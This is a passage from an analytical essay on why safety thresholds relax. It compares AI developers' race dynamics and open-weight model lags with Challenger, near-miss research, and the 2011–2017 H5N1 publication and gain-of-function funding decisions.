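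National rivalry can have a similar effect on scientists who care nothing for credit. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. The physics was no less dangerous when war broke out, but he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. By confiding in colleagues, he set off Britain's own bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A biologist or a government could similarly start work on a pathogen because an enemy might be doing so, and secrecy would make that suspicion hard to check.

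### Talk of an arms race

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, think a similar mistake is weakening standards for AI. Their April 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that no public body had decided how much risk from AI society should accept. It said AI companies and safety organizations had filled the gap and used a supposed arms race with China to justify adopting AI quickly in military and other critical systems.

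Khlaaf and Myers West cite as evidence a change in how the term "safety case" is used. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI developers apply the term to much vaguer claims about what a general-purpose model will not do. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials will mistake the new meaning for the old and approve systems that fall well short of military standards. An enemy could exploit the flaws in those systems, so a policy adopted to keep the United States ahead of China could leave it weaker.

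They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to a risk of death of at most one in 10,000 per year. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate the risks and society should decide which to accept. The United States developed strict limits for nuclear safety even though it was in a real arms race at the time.

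The comparison shows that rivalry does not have to lower thresholds, but the two cases are less similar than they look. Starr's limit was for power stations, and the United States would not have lost its lead in nuclear weapons by building one later. AI companies believe that they do lose their position when they delay a model. Khlaaf and Myers West also make a stronger case that agreed limits are absent than that limits have drifted, since they do not identify an AI threshold that was in force and then fell because of arms-race talk. Their point about who decides is harder to answer, because a company that sets T for everybody else also loses money by keeping T low.

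### Whether a cautious leader should stop alone

Developers reply that if a cautious company stops, a less cautious one may take the lead. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation, according to Semafor. Whether the developers are right depends on how far behind the other companies are, how much less careful those companies are, and what exactly the leader stops doing.

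Suppose a leading developer has a model with strong safeguards that would cause one unit of harm a month if released. In five months a rival will release an equally capable model without safeguards, which will cause three units a month, and anyone who wants to do harm will switch to it. If the leader withholds its model for a year, the rival's model causes 7 × 3 = 21 units of harm. If the leader releases, its model causes five more units before the rival's arrives. Releasing is safer only if it prevents more than 5 of the rival's 21 units, or about 24%. If the rival were one month behind, preventing just over 3% of the harm from its model would be enough. If it were ten months behind, its model would cause only six units in the year, so even preventing all of that harm would not offset the ten units added by releasing.

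Current gaps between open-weight and closed models are of a size that could support either answer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the date of each major open-weight release with the date when a public closed model first reached the same score. Several of the biggest releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was almost six months behind on December 1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks models can complete.

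The gap in hacking ability appears to be somewhat larger, and it is less clear that it is closing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). CAISI, the US government's testing center, reached a similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which matched the model's hacking ability to that of a closed model released four months earlier. But by October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but was far behind the leading American models, according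 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Most of these comparisons start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally strong models in private before then. A leader that withholds its best model could therefore have a longer lead than the figures suggest.

The followers do seem to be less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that testers gave it.

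In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). All three companies have frontier safety frameworks, so if one of them stopped, the lead would pass at once to a company with broadly similar rules. The developers whose models refuse almost nothing are months further back, and they would take the lead only if all the companies ahead of them stopped for that long.

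The kind of harm the leader wants to prevent also matters. A careful company can reduce accidents by winning ordinary users away from a careless rival, but it has much less influence over criminals, who will choose the model with the weakest safeguards however good the careful company's product is. Releasing a guarded model therefore probably prevents little of the deliberate misuse that an unguarded one will allow a few months later. Withholding it at least gives defenders those months to prepare, which AISI cites as one reason the gap matters.

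The case for continuing to develop models is stronger than the case for releasing them. A company that stops developing falls further behind its competitors every month. One that keeps a finished model private can still improve it, use it for its own research and share it with defenders, though it gives up revenue that would have paid for the next model. Withholding a model may also slow competitors that are behind, because they cannot easily copy a model they cannot use. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may help explain Kimi K3's uneven results.

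Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives a rough idea of how cautious a leader can be. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader well ahead can take precautions and still win, but one tied for first place can't take any without falling behind. By that standard, the top companies can do little to be careful alone, though they would have several months for precautions if they slowed down together.

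Each company also has to judge for itself whether it is more cautious than its rivals. If five developers each believe the other four are more reckless, all five can use this argument to keep going, even though at least four of them are wrong.

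## The view that people get used to danger

A threshold can also relax when no rival has moved and nobody has learned anything new. Suppose an experiment carries a 1% chance of a serious accident each time a laboratory runs it. The chance of completing 20 runs without a serious accident is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If 100 laboratories each run it 20 times, about 82 of them will have no serious accident. Their staff will have experienced the cost and delay of precautions 20 times but will only have read about the danger.

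The case for habituation rests on an imbalance in what people notice. They feel the burden of caution every day but may go years without seeing the danger, so they can come to find the rules excessive even without a rival, a financial motive or any dishonesty. Habituation can therefore explain how an organization gradually exceeds its own limits while its staff sincerely believe they are respecting them.

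### How Challenger's damaged seals became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup, and under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage either one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the Challenger launch decision to the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organization repeatedly reinterpret signs of danger until the signs seem normal. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) disagrees with the common explanation that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly overruled their engineers. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, Vaughan found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to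 be at risk.

It began when engineers found damage to an O-ring after an early flight. They officially acknowledged the danger, ran tests and arrived at an explanation. NASA then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next few launches went well before the damage came back, as Vaughan recounts in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers added a heat-resistant putty as extra sealant. Their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

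Engineers and managers had a reason for each decision, but they made the mistake of judging new damage against the damage they had accepted last time, rather than against the original design, which allowed none. A limit that rises by a fifth at each review is more than six times as high after ten reviews, even though nobody approved an increase that large.

NASA eventually waived its requirements for the O-rings so that shuttles could fly with slight erosion. The backup ring had held every time, and even the worst erosion so far had not caused a failure, so engineers worked on the problem without much urgency. The morning of Challenger's last launch was much colder than any earlier launch morning, and engineers warned about the temperature. The original standard would have required someone to show that it was safe to fly, but now the engineers had to convince managers that it was unsafe,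 and they did not have enough data to do so.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident, too few flights to show which estimate was right. A run of 24 safe flights has a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' rate and a nearly 100% chance at the managers' rate.

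Vaughan chose Challenger because it ended in disaster, and a study of one disaster can show how normalization works but not how often it leads to harm. Engineers routinely accept small anomalies in working systems, and usually no harm results. The NIH also relaxed its recombinant DNA rules in small steps, and nobody now calls that deviance. Vaughan did find a similar process behind the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. NASA had tightened its procedures after Challenger, but the space historian Andrew Chaikin says that awareness of risk fades over time.

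### Drift under cost pressure

Vaughan explains how people come to accept a warning sign. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explains why they keep moving toward the danger. He pictures work as movement within a space with three edges. Beyond the first the organization fails financially, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers favor variations that save money, and workers favor ones that save effort. Both preferences move the work away from the first two edges and toward the third.

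People often can't see how close they are to an accident, so they may not pull back. Hazardous industries use several layers of defense, and losing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose something goes wrong at a chemical plant ten times a year, and each of three independent safeguards misses one problem in ten. A problem gets past all three and causes an accident about once a century. If staff stop maintaining one safeguard, the plant can expect an accident about once a decade. The staff still have about a 90% chance of a year without an accident, after which they may well conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. If another department then neglects a second safeguard for the same reason, the plant can expect an accident about once a year.

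Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ferry carried too many passengers, and managers pressed the crew for time. The people responsible worked in different departments and companies, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined. An ordinary lapse was then enough to cause the accident. Rasmussen argues that without that lapse, another would very likely have caused it later.

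The model does not isolate habituation, because much of the pressure in it comes from competition. Competition explains why people cut a safeguard, and a year without accidents afterwards helps explain why they don't restore it. Rasmussen thinks safety campaigns can counter these pressures, but only while someone keeps them going.

### Learning from rare events and near misses

Experiments can remove the competition and test whether experience alone makes people bolder. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the people who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by drawing sample outcomes.

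Small samples are part of the reason. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. People also give extra weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare event. The same tendency can make them too cautious just after an accident. A committee reading its first risk assessment is deciding from a description. After approving 20 projects without incident, its members also have experience, and they may give the rare disaster less weight than they did at first.

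Near misses could correct this, because they are more common than disasters. If the experiment with a 1% chance of an accident also has a 10% chance of a near miss, a laboratory that runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. Whether a near miss makes the staff more careful depends on how they interpret it.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which chance had helped to prevent a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower only after a failure.

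Participants in a second set of experiments decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover in conditions that could damage its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. As they later described the choice in the *Harvard Business Review*, there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Three-quarters of the people who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

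Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found it in both members of the public and professional risk analysts. After a near miss, both groups chose less flood insurance (some people chose none) and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

The effect depends on how people see the near miss. In a later paper, the same three researchers found that people took more risks if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur. If they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect weakened and they took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Schneier (2015) reprints the paper's abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

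In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked for the reason and found that harmless near misses made people more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks. In the release rule, they lowered their estimate of R and left T unchanged. A committee that got used to danger in this way could truthfully say that its tolerance had not changed.

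Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of South Carolinians who faced two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed the state, but the unnecessary evacuation was only a minor factor when people decided whether to leave before Fran. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found more support for habituation in the records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents but tended to ignore less obvious near misses.

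The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman gives an example closer to laboratory biology. Hospital staff learn from treating less dangerous diseases that mistakes in infection control usually do no harm. Relying on that experience can be deadly when the next patient has Ebola.

### Separating habituation from learning

The main objection to the habituation view is that a record without accidents is some evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a short record puts only a loose upper limit on the accident rate, but it is still reasonable for a committee to be somewhat less concerned after 20 safe runs. Critics who call all loss of concern complacency are assuming what they need to prove.

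The reply is that relaxation counts as habituation only to the extent that the evidence does not justify it. Suppose a committee thinks the accident rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% per run, and that an accident would kill 100 people. Its average estimate of the rate is 5.5%, so R is 5.5 expected deaths per run. Twenty safe runs in a row have an 82% chance of happening at the lower rate and a 12% chance at the higher one. After them, the committee should be about 87% confident in the lower rate, and its estimate of R should fall to about 2.2.

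If the committee's tolerance is 1 and nobody else has released similar work, it should still withhold. But if its members feel safe enough to act as though the rate were 0.5%, they will treat R as 0.5 and release. The fall in R from 5.5 to 2.2 is due to learning, and the further fall to 0.5 is due to habituation.

In practice this division is hard to make because it depends on what the committee initially believed. If its members had initially been 90% confident in the lower rate, the same 20 runs would justify an estimate of about 1.1%. Committees seldom record their initial beliefs, so two honest critics can disagree about how much of a decision was due to habituation.

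The rover experiment faces the same objection. If each storm has a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover has only a 22% chance of surviving three, so a driver who hears that it did has some reason to doubt the 40% figure. Dillon and Tinsley considered this possibility and concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This is the best experimental reason to call the effect habituation rather than learning, but it isn't conclusive, because participants may have repeated the official figure while privately doubting it.

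### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can observe a committee's reasoning directly, so the practical way to compare the explanations is to look at what happened before and after each change.

| What to look for | Better evidence | Competition | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | New analysis or a new safeguard | A rival's release or looser rule | A period without harm, and no new analysis |
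| Pace | Uneven, following the findings | Often sudden, following rivals' moves | Gradual, with each step close to the last |
| Response to bad findings | The threshold tightens | Little tightening unless rivals tighten too | People reinterpret the findings as acceptable |
| After an accident | Stricter rules last until someone learns more | Stricter rules last if they bind rivals too | Stricter rules fade as memories do |
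| Who relaxes first | Those who have seen the new results | Those with the most to lose from delay | Those with the longest harmless exposure |

Better evidence and habituation are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both can lead to relaxation after a quiet period. Checking for a new analysis before each decision helps, but it isn't enough. NASA's engineers studied the O-ring damage repeatedly before the Challenger disaster, so this check alone would have credited the agency with learning. It is more revealing to ask whether the analysis could have led to a stricter rule, and whether the analysts compared their findings with the original limit or with the last exception.

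A rival's release fits all three explanations. It raises B and puts commercial pressure on other developers. Months of public use without serious harm would then be some evidence about the danger of similar models, and would also give everyone time to get used to that danger. If rivals release slightly stronger models every few weeks, competition will produce the same gradual change as habituation.

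The timing of a change can still count against an explanation. Competition is unlikely to explain why a rule was relaxed before any rival moved, and better evidence is unlikely to explain why one was relaxed just after alarming results. A missing analysis is harder to interpret. AI developers have changed some of their frameworks without announcing it, and if an outsider finds no published reason, they cannot tell whether the company did no analysis or kept it private.

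## Withholding and then publishing the H5N1 transmission papers

In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that two journals leave key details out of two papers on bird flu. On March 30, 2012, the same advisers recommended publishing both papers in full. Habituation probably had little effect in just over three months, especially since the leading researchers had suspended the disputed experiments for most of that time. Competition is not an obvious cause either, because the advisers did not cite a rival's publication as a reason. The remaining explanation is better evidence, and the record is detailed enough to judge how much of the reversal that explains.

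### What the two groups found

The H5N1 bird flu virus seldom infects people, but it often kills those it does infect. By the spring of 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 576 human cases since 2003, of which 339 (59%) were fatal. That count leaves out undiagnosed mild cases, and scientists disagreed about how many there were. Most patients had caught the virus from birds. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between mammals.

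Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin found that H5N1 could probably gain the ability to spread between people. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The NIH helped pay for both projects. The results were a warning that such a virus might arise naturally, but the details might also help somebody make one.

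### From redaction to full publication

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that could be misused. Its acting chair described the board's first decision on the H5N1 papers in Keim (2012), *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*. In November 2011 the board unanimously opposed publishing them in full, and by a split vote it recommended redacted versions. The NIH announced this advice on December 20. *Science* and *Nature* were free to ignore it, but they held the papers back.

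The board had never given such advice before. In 2005 it supported open publication of studies that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people.

On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. They would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with the viruses that already spread between ferrets.

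The WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva on February 16 and 17, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. According to its report, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the participants preferred full publication on public health grounds and agreed that redaction was not workable. But they first wanted a safety review and a plan for explaining the work to the public, with the moratorium continuing in the meantime.

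The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. All 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once some scientific points were clarified. The health secretary and the NIH director accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22.

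### What the board learned about the danger

The best-known new information was that Fouchier's virus killed none of the ferrets that caught it through the air, as *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets* (2012) reports. The virus was fatal only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. Many people had understood that ferrets infected through the air died, and a board member who had believed this had a good reason to lower his or her estimate of R.

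It is less clear that the information was new. *Science versus Spin* (Sandman, 2012) traces how Fouchier's public account changed. After Fouchier spoke at a conference in Malta in September 2011, *New Scientist* reported that the airborne virus had killed ferrets. In January, ABC News reported that all 40 of his ferrets had died. Sandman found no public correction before February 29, when Fouchier told a scientific meeting that airborne infection had not killed any ferrets and that the virus seemed to spread poorly.

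Fouchier blamed the press and said his original manuscript had been clear. Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read it, said it had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal. Sandman suspects that Fouchier played up the danger while he wanted attention and played it down once publication was at risk. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the original manuscript. But the experiments were finished before the board first voted, so on this point the board later received a better description of existing results, from a scientist who wanted to publish them.

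The results were also limited. Fouchier said that seven ferrets had caught the virus through the air. All seven survived. If the virus killed 59% of infected ferrets, the chance of that would be about 0.2%. If it killed 2%, roughly the death rate of the 1918 flu, the chance would be 87%. The seven survivors are therefore good evidence against a 59% death rate in ferrets, but not against one as high as that of the 1918 flu. They are also weak evidence of how the virus would affect people.

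Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. *Biological Security* (2012), the record of an April hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, includes his reasons. The modified virus killed ferrets just as the natural virus did when researchers put it directly into their airways, so he saw no evidence that it would be milder in humans. He also said that a strain 100 times less lethal than H5N1 would still endanger millions of people if it spread like seasonal flu, which can infect a billion people in a year. At a death rate of 0.6%, a billion infections would cause 6 million deaths. If publication created even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a pandemic, that would be 6,000 expected deaths.

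The correction also can't explain why the board changed its mind about Kawaoka's paper. In a January 31 article that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted, board members defended redacting both papers while noting that high pathogenicity had persisted in only one of the experiments. They apparently already knew that Kawaoka's virus was milder but still opposed publishing his methods. Two months later, the board voted unanimously to publish them.

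### When redaction stopped being an option

In December, officials had hoped to give the missing details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. The board asked about this plan in March and learned that the government had not found a secure way to do it. The WHO group had already concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. Somebody would have to decide who qualified and keep the details confidential among recipients in many countries with different laws.

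Export controls were a further legal problem. In March, the Dutch government said it was investigating whether it could use them to block Fouchier's paper. It then used them to keep Fouchier from sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. The controls therefore delayed publication and cannot have been a reason for it, although they show how hard it was to move sensitive details across borders.

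The lack of a system for sharing details with selected readers changed the choice between redaction and full publication, even though full publication was no less dangerous. Suppose full publication would prevent 10 expected deaths by helping health officials and cause 4 through misuse, while redacted papers, with the details going to selected readers, would prevent 9 and cause 1. Redaction is then better, with a net gain of 8 lives against 6. But if nobody can share the details securely, the redacted papers might prevent only 3 deaths and still cause 1. Full publication is then better, with a net gain of 6 lives against 2.

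This raises T in the release rule. The decision-maker accepts 4 expected deaths instead of 1 because the safer way of getting most of the benefit is no longer available. Losing that option can be a good reason to publish, but it is not evidence that publication is safe. The reason also depends on a practical failure that someone might later fix. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) urged the government to build a sharing system soon, because the board expected more findings too risky to distribute widely.

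The WHO group also objected to redaction because the researchers had used well-known techniques, so knowledgeable scientists could probably work out the redacted details. Keim similarly reported that a classified briefing in March left many board members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse.

Both points imply that baseline risk was already high. But the techniques had been just as well known in December, so this argument does not depend on any rise in B since then. The board's estimate of B had changed, and the members could do little to check it because the officials who briefed them did not show them the underlying intelligence. Keim told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the members had to take the assessment largely on faith and that it greatly affected their decisions.

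### Surveillance and diplomacy

The majority also thought publication would do more good than the board had assumed in December. New, unpublished field data suggested that knowing which mutations mattered could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that each mutation in Fouchier's virus had appeared in natural strains, though no single strain had all of them.

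The threat of a natural pandemic matters to the decision only if publishing would help prevent or contain one, a benefit that could justify a higher T. The threat does not itself reduce the marginal risk of publishing, because deaths in a natural pandemic would add equally to R and B.

The six dissenters doubted that this benefit would come soon. They argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that too much attention to the laboratory mutations might distract health officials from more important ones. Existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Inglesby pointed out that few laboratories promptly analyzed genetic samples from birds, and that officials would cull an infected flock whatever mutations the virus carried.

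Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, replied that the agency would do little research if it looked only at short-term benefits. This is a reasonable defense of doing the experiments but a weaker defense of publishing their details at once, because if the benefits are years away, less is lost by waiting for a secure way to share the details.

There were also diplomatic reasons to publish. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply virus samples to foreign laboratories, and the WHO's members had only recently agreed on terms for sharing the samples and the benefits. The board's majority feared that redaction would make the United States appear to be withholding health information from the countries most at risk. Keim described some of the agreements involved as very fragile. Losing that cooperation could lead to deaths, so preserving it was a legitimate further reason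 to accept more risk, but it did not show that the risk was smaller.

The board also cited a new government policy, released on the first day of its meeting, that required agencies to review the risks of federal research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy could make future experiments safer, but it came too late to lower R for the two papers the researchers had already written.

### The complaint about the second meeting

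Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, complained to the NIH in April that its staff had arranged the meeting to favor publication. His letter leaked. He did not allege a sinister motive, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), but he thought officials had looked for a way out of a dilemma instead of carefully weighing the risks and benefits. (Osterholm directed the research center that publishes CIDRAP News.)

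He objected that the board had not heard from any disinterested expert on how easily others could repeat the work, or from anyone doing front-line surveillance of H5N1. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. It had not addressed the possibility of irresponsible scientists repeating the experiments in laboratories without proper precautions.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said she had sent members a draft agenda a week before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm, and that the NIH had no record of him suggesting other experts. She added that officials from the WHO and the US agriculture department had represented surveillance work, that the board's own members were experts, and that many of them had found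 the briefing thorough.

Keim also conceded to the senators that the witness list was biased, because the main speakers were the two researchers and one of their collaborators, all of whom wanted the work published. He did not think this had misled the board, whose members judge other scientists' claims for a living and had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours.

Keim's answer is fairly convincing on the virology but less so on the risk of misuse and the politics of withholding, where the members were not experts and could not examine the evidence. Osterholm's complaint does not show that a balanced agenda would have changed the result, since six members heard the same speakers and voted no. But the vote would have tied if only three more members had dissented. In its November draft report, the NSABB accepted that assessments like these depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

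The dissent also bears on habituation. Keim said that most of those who voted to publish were still troubled by the research, which suggests they had not grown used to the danger. The decision could still have been the first in a series of small steps like the ones NASA took with its O-rings. Osterholm revealed that Fouchier had told the board about a further result not in his paper, and asked how the board would treat a manuscript that went only slightly beyond the one it had just approved. The majority had partly anticipated this problem and advised Fouchier not to add anything that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

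### The end of the moratorium

The researchers extended the 60-day moratorium to a year while governments reviewed the safety conditions for the work. In October 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) called for scientists with official approval to resume. All the original signatories declared the moratorium over in January 2013.

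Fouchier and García-Sastre's letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature. That was equally true a year earlier, so it cannot explain why the researchers resumed when they did. Their other reason fits the timing better, since they had stopped to allow time for discussion and safety reviews, and some countries had now finished theirs. Still, most of the people who decided that these conditions were close enough to being met were researchers whose work the moratorium had stopped.

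In February 2013 the US health department adopted special criteria for funding experiments likely to make H5N1 transmissible through the air between mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, lists seven conditions, all of them mandatory:

- The virus could arise through natural evolution.
- The research addresses a question of great importance to public health.
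- No safer method could feasibly answer the question.
- The researchers can manage the risk of accidents.
- They can also manage the risk of theft or misuse.
- They expect to share the results widely.
- The type of funding allows proper oversight.

Officials above the NIH would review each proposal and could veto it. Epstein considers the first condition the most important because it rules out creating a disease that would probably never have existed otherwise. Under the condition on sharing, the department should not pay for an experiment whose results would have to stay secret. This addressed the problem that had made redaction unworkable.

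The starting point therefore determines whether this episode counts as a relaxation. The threshold was lower in December 2011, when the board withheld details that it allowed in March 2012. But before 2011 the United States had no general policy for research that might create a pandemic virus, and researchers who wanted federal money for H5N1 transmission work in 2013 faced a stricter review than Fouchier and Kawaoka had. The new criteria did not state how much risk was acceptable, so T was still a matter of judgment. They covered only H5N1 until August 2013, when the department added another bird flu virus, H7N9. Comparable work on SARS and MERS continued without such a review until the funding pause of October 2014.

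## The funding pause of 2014 to 2017 and the work it let resume

In 2014, staff at high-security federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and avian flu, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*. These accidents stopped the SARS and MERS work, though they had nothing to do with gain-of-function research. On October 17, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced that the government would release no new money for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The accidents had led officials to reassess the balance of risks and benefits, according to a set of questions and answers from the U.S. Government (2014).

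It was reasonable to raise the estimate of R after the accidents, because well-equipped laboratories that make mistakes with anthrax will probably make mistakes with a modified flu virus too. The accidents also raised the estimate for work on natural flu viruses, but the pause did not cover most of that work.

### What the pause stopped

The pause applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Scientists could still study natural viruses, run computer models and work with isolated genes. Officials stopped the affected experiments under government contracts but asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily.

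The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. According to the Congressional Research Service, the pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions. The U.S. Government (2014) allowed an exception only if the head of the funding agency found the research "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Seven exemptions out of 18 suggests that either the first sweep was too broad or officials interpreted "urgently necessary" generously. An analyst told the government's biosecurity advisers that some scientists whose work may not have been covered also stopped, because they could not tell whether the pause applied to them (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016).

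Officials planned to finish their review and adopt a new policy in less than a year. The pause lasted three years and two months.

### What the Gryphon study measured

The NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits of the research. The firm's report was 1,001 pages long (CIDRAP, *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*). The lead investigator presented the method and main results to the NSABB in January 2016 (Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*).

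Casagrande's team treated the risk of an accident as the product of three quantities: the probability that someone outside the laboratory's containment becomes infected, the probability that the outbreak then escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. To estimate the first, the team drew fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of mistakes and equipment failures that could let a virus out. To estimate the other two, it simulated how the virus would spread.

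The team then compared each modified virus with a natural one. For example, if scientists altered a recently circulating seasonal flu virus to evade people's existing immunity, it would be two to three times as likely to escape local control and might cause ten times as many deaths. Multiplied together, these make the risk roughly 20 to 30 times as high.

Stricter containment could offset some of this increase. The team estimated that work with pandemic flu strains, which is done under such containment, was about a tenth as likely to infect someone as ordinary work with seasonal flu, mostly because of extra respiratory protection for workers. If the same precautions cut the risk from the altered seasonal virus to a tenth, it would still be two to three times as high as before the alteration.

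Bird flu was the most important case for the paused research. Natural bird flu viruses spread too poorly between people to cause a pandemic, so making them more transmissible could greatly raise the risk. According to the January results, a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would be more dangerous than any natural strain yet identified. H5N1 had killed 59% of its recorded human cases, so a transmissible version could be a tenth as lethal and still meet the 5% threshold. Casagrande cautioned, however, that nobody could predict how a virus would spread through a city from how it spread between caged ferrets.

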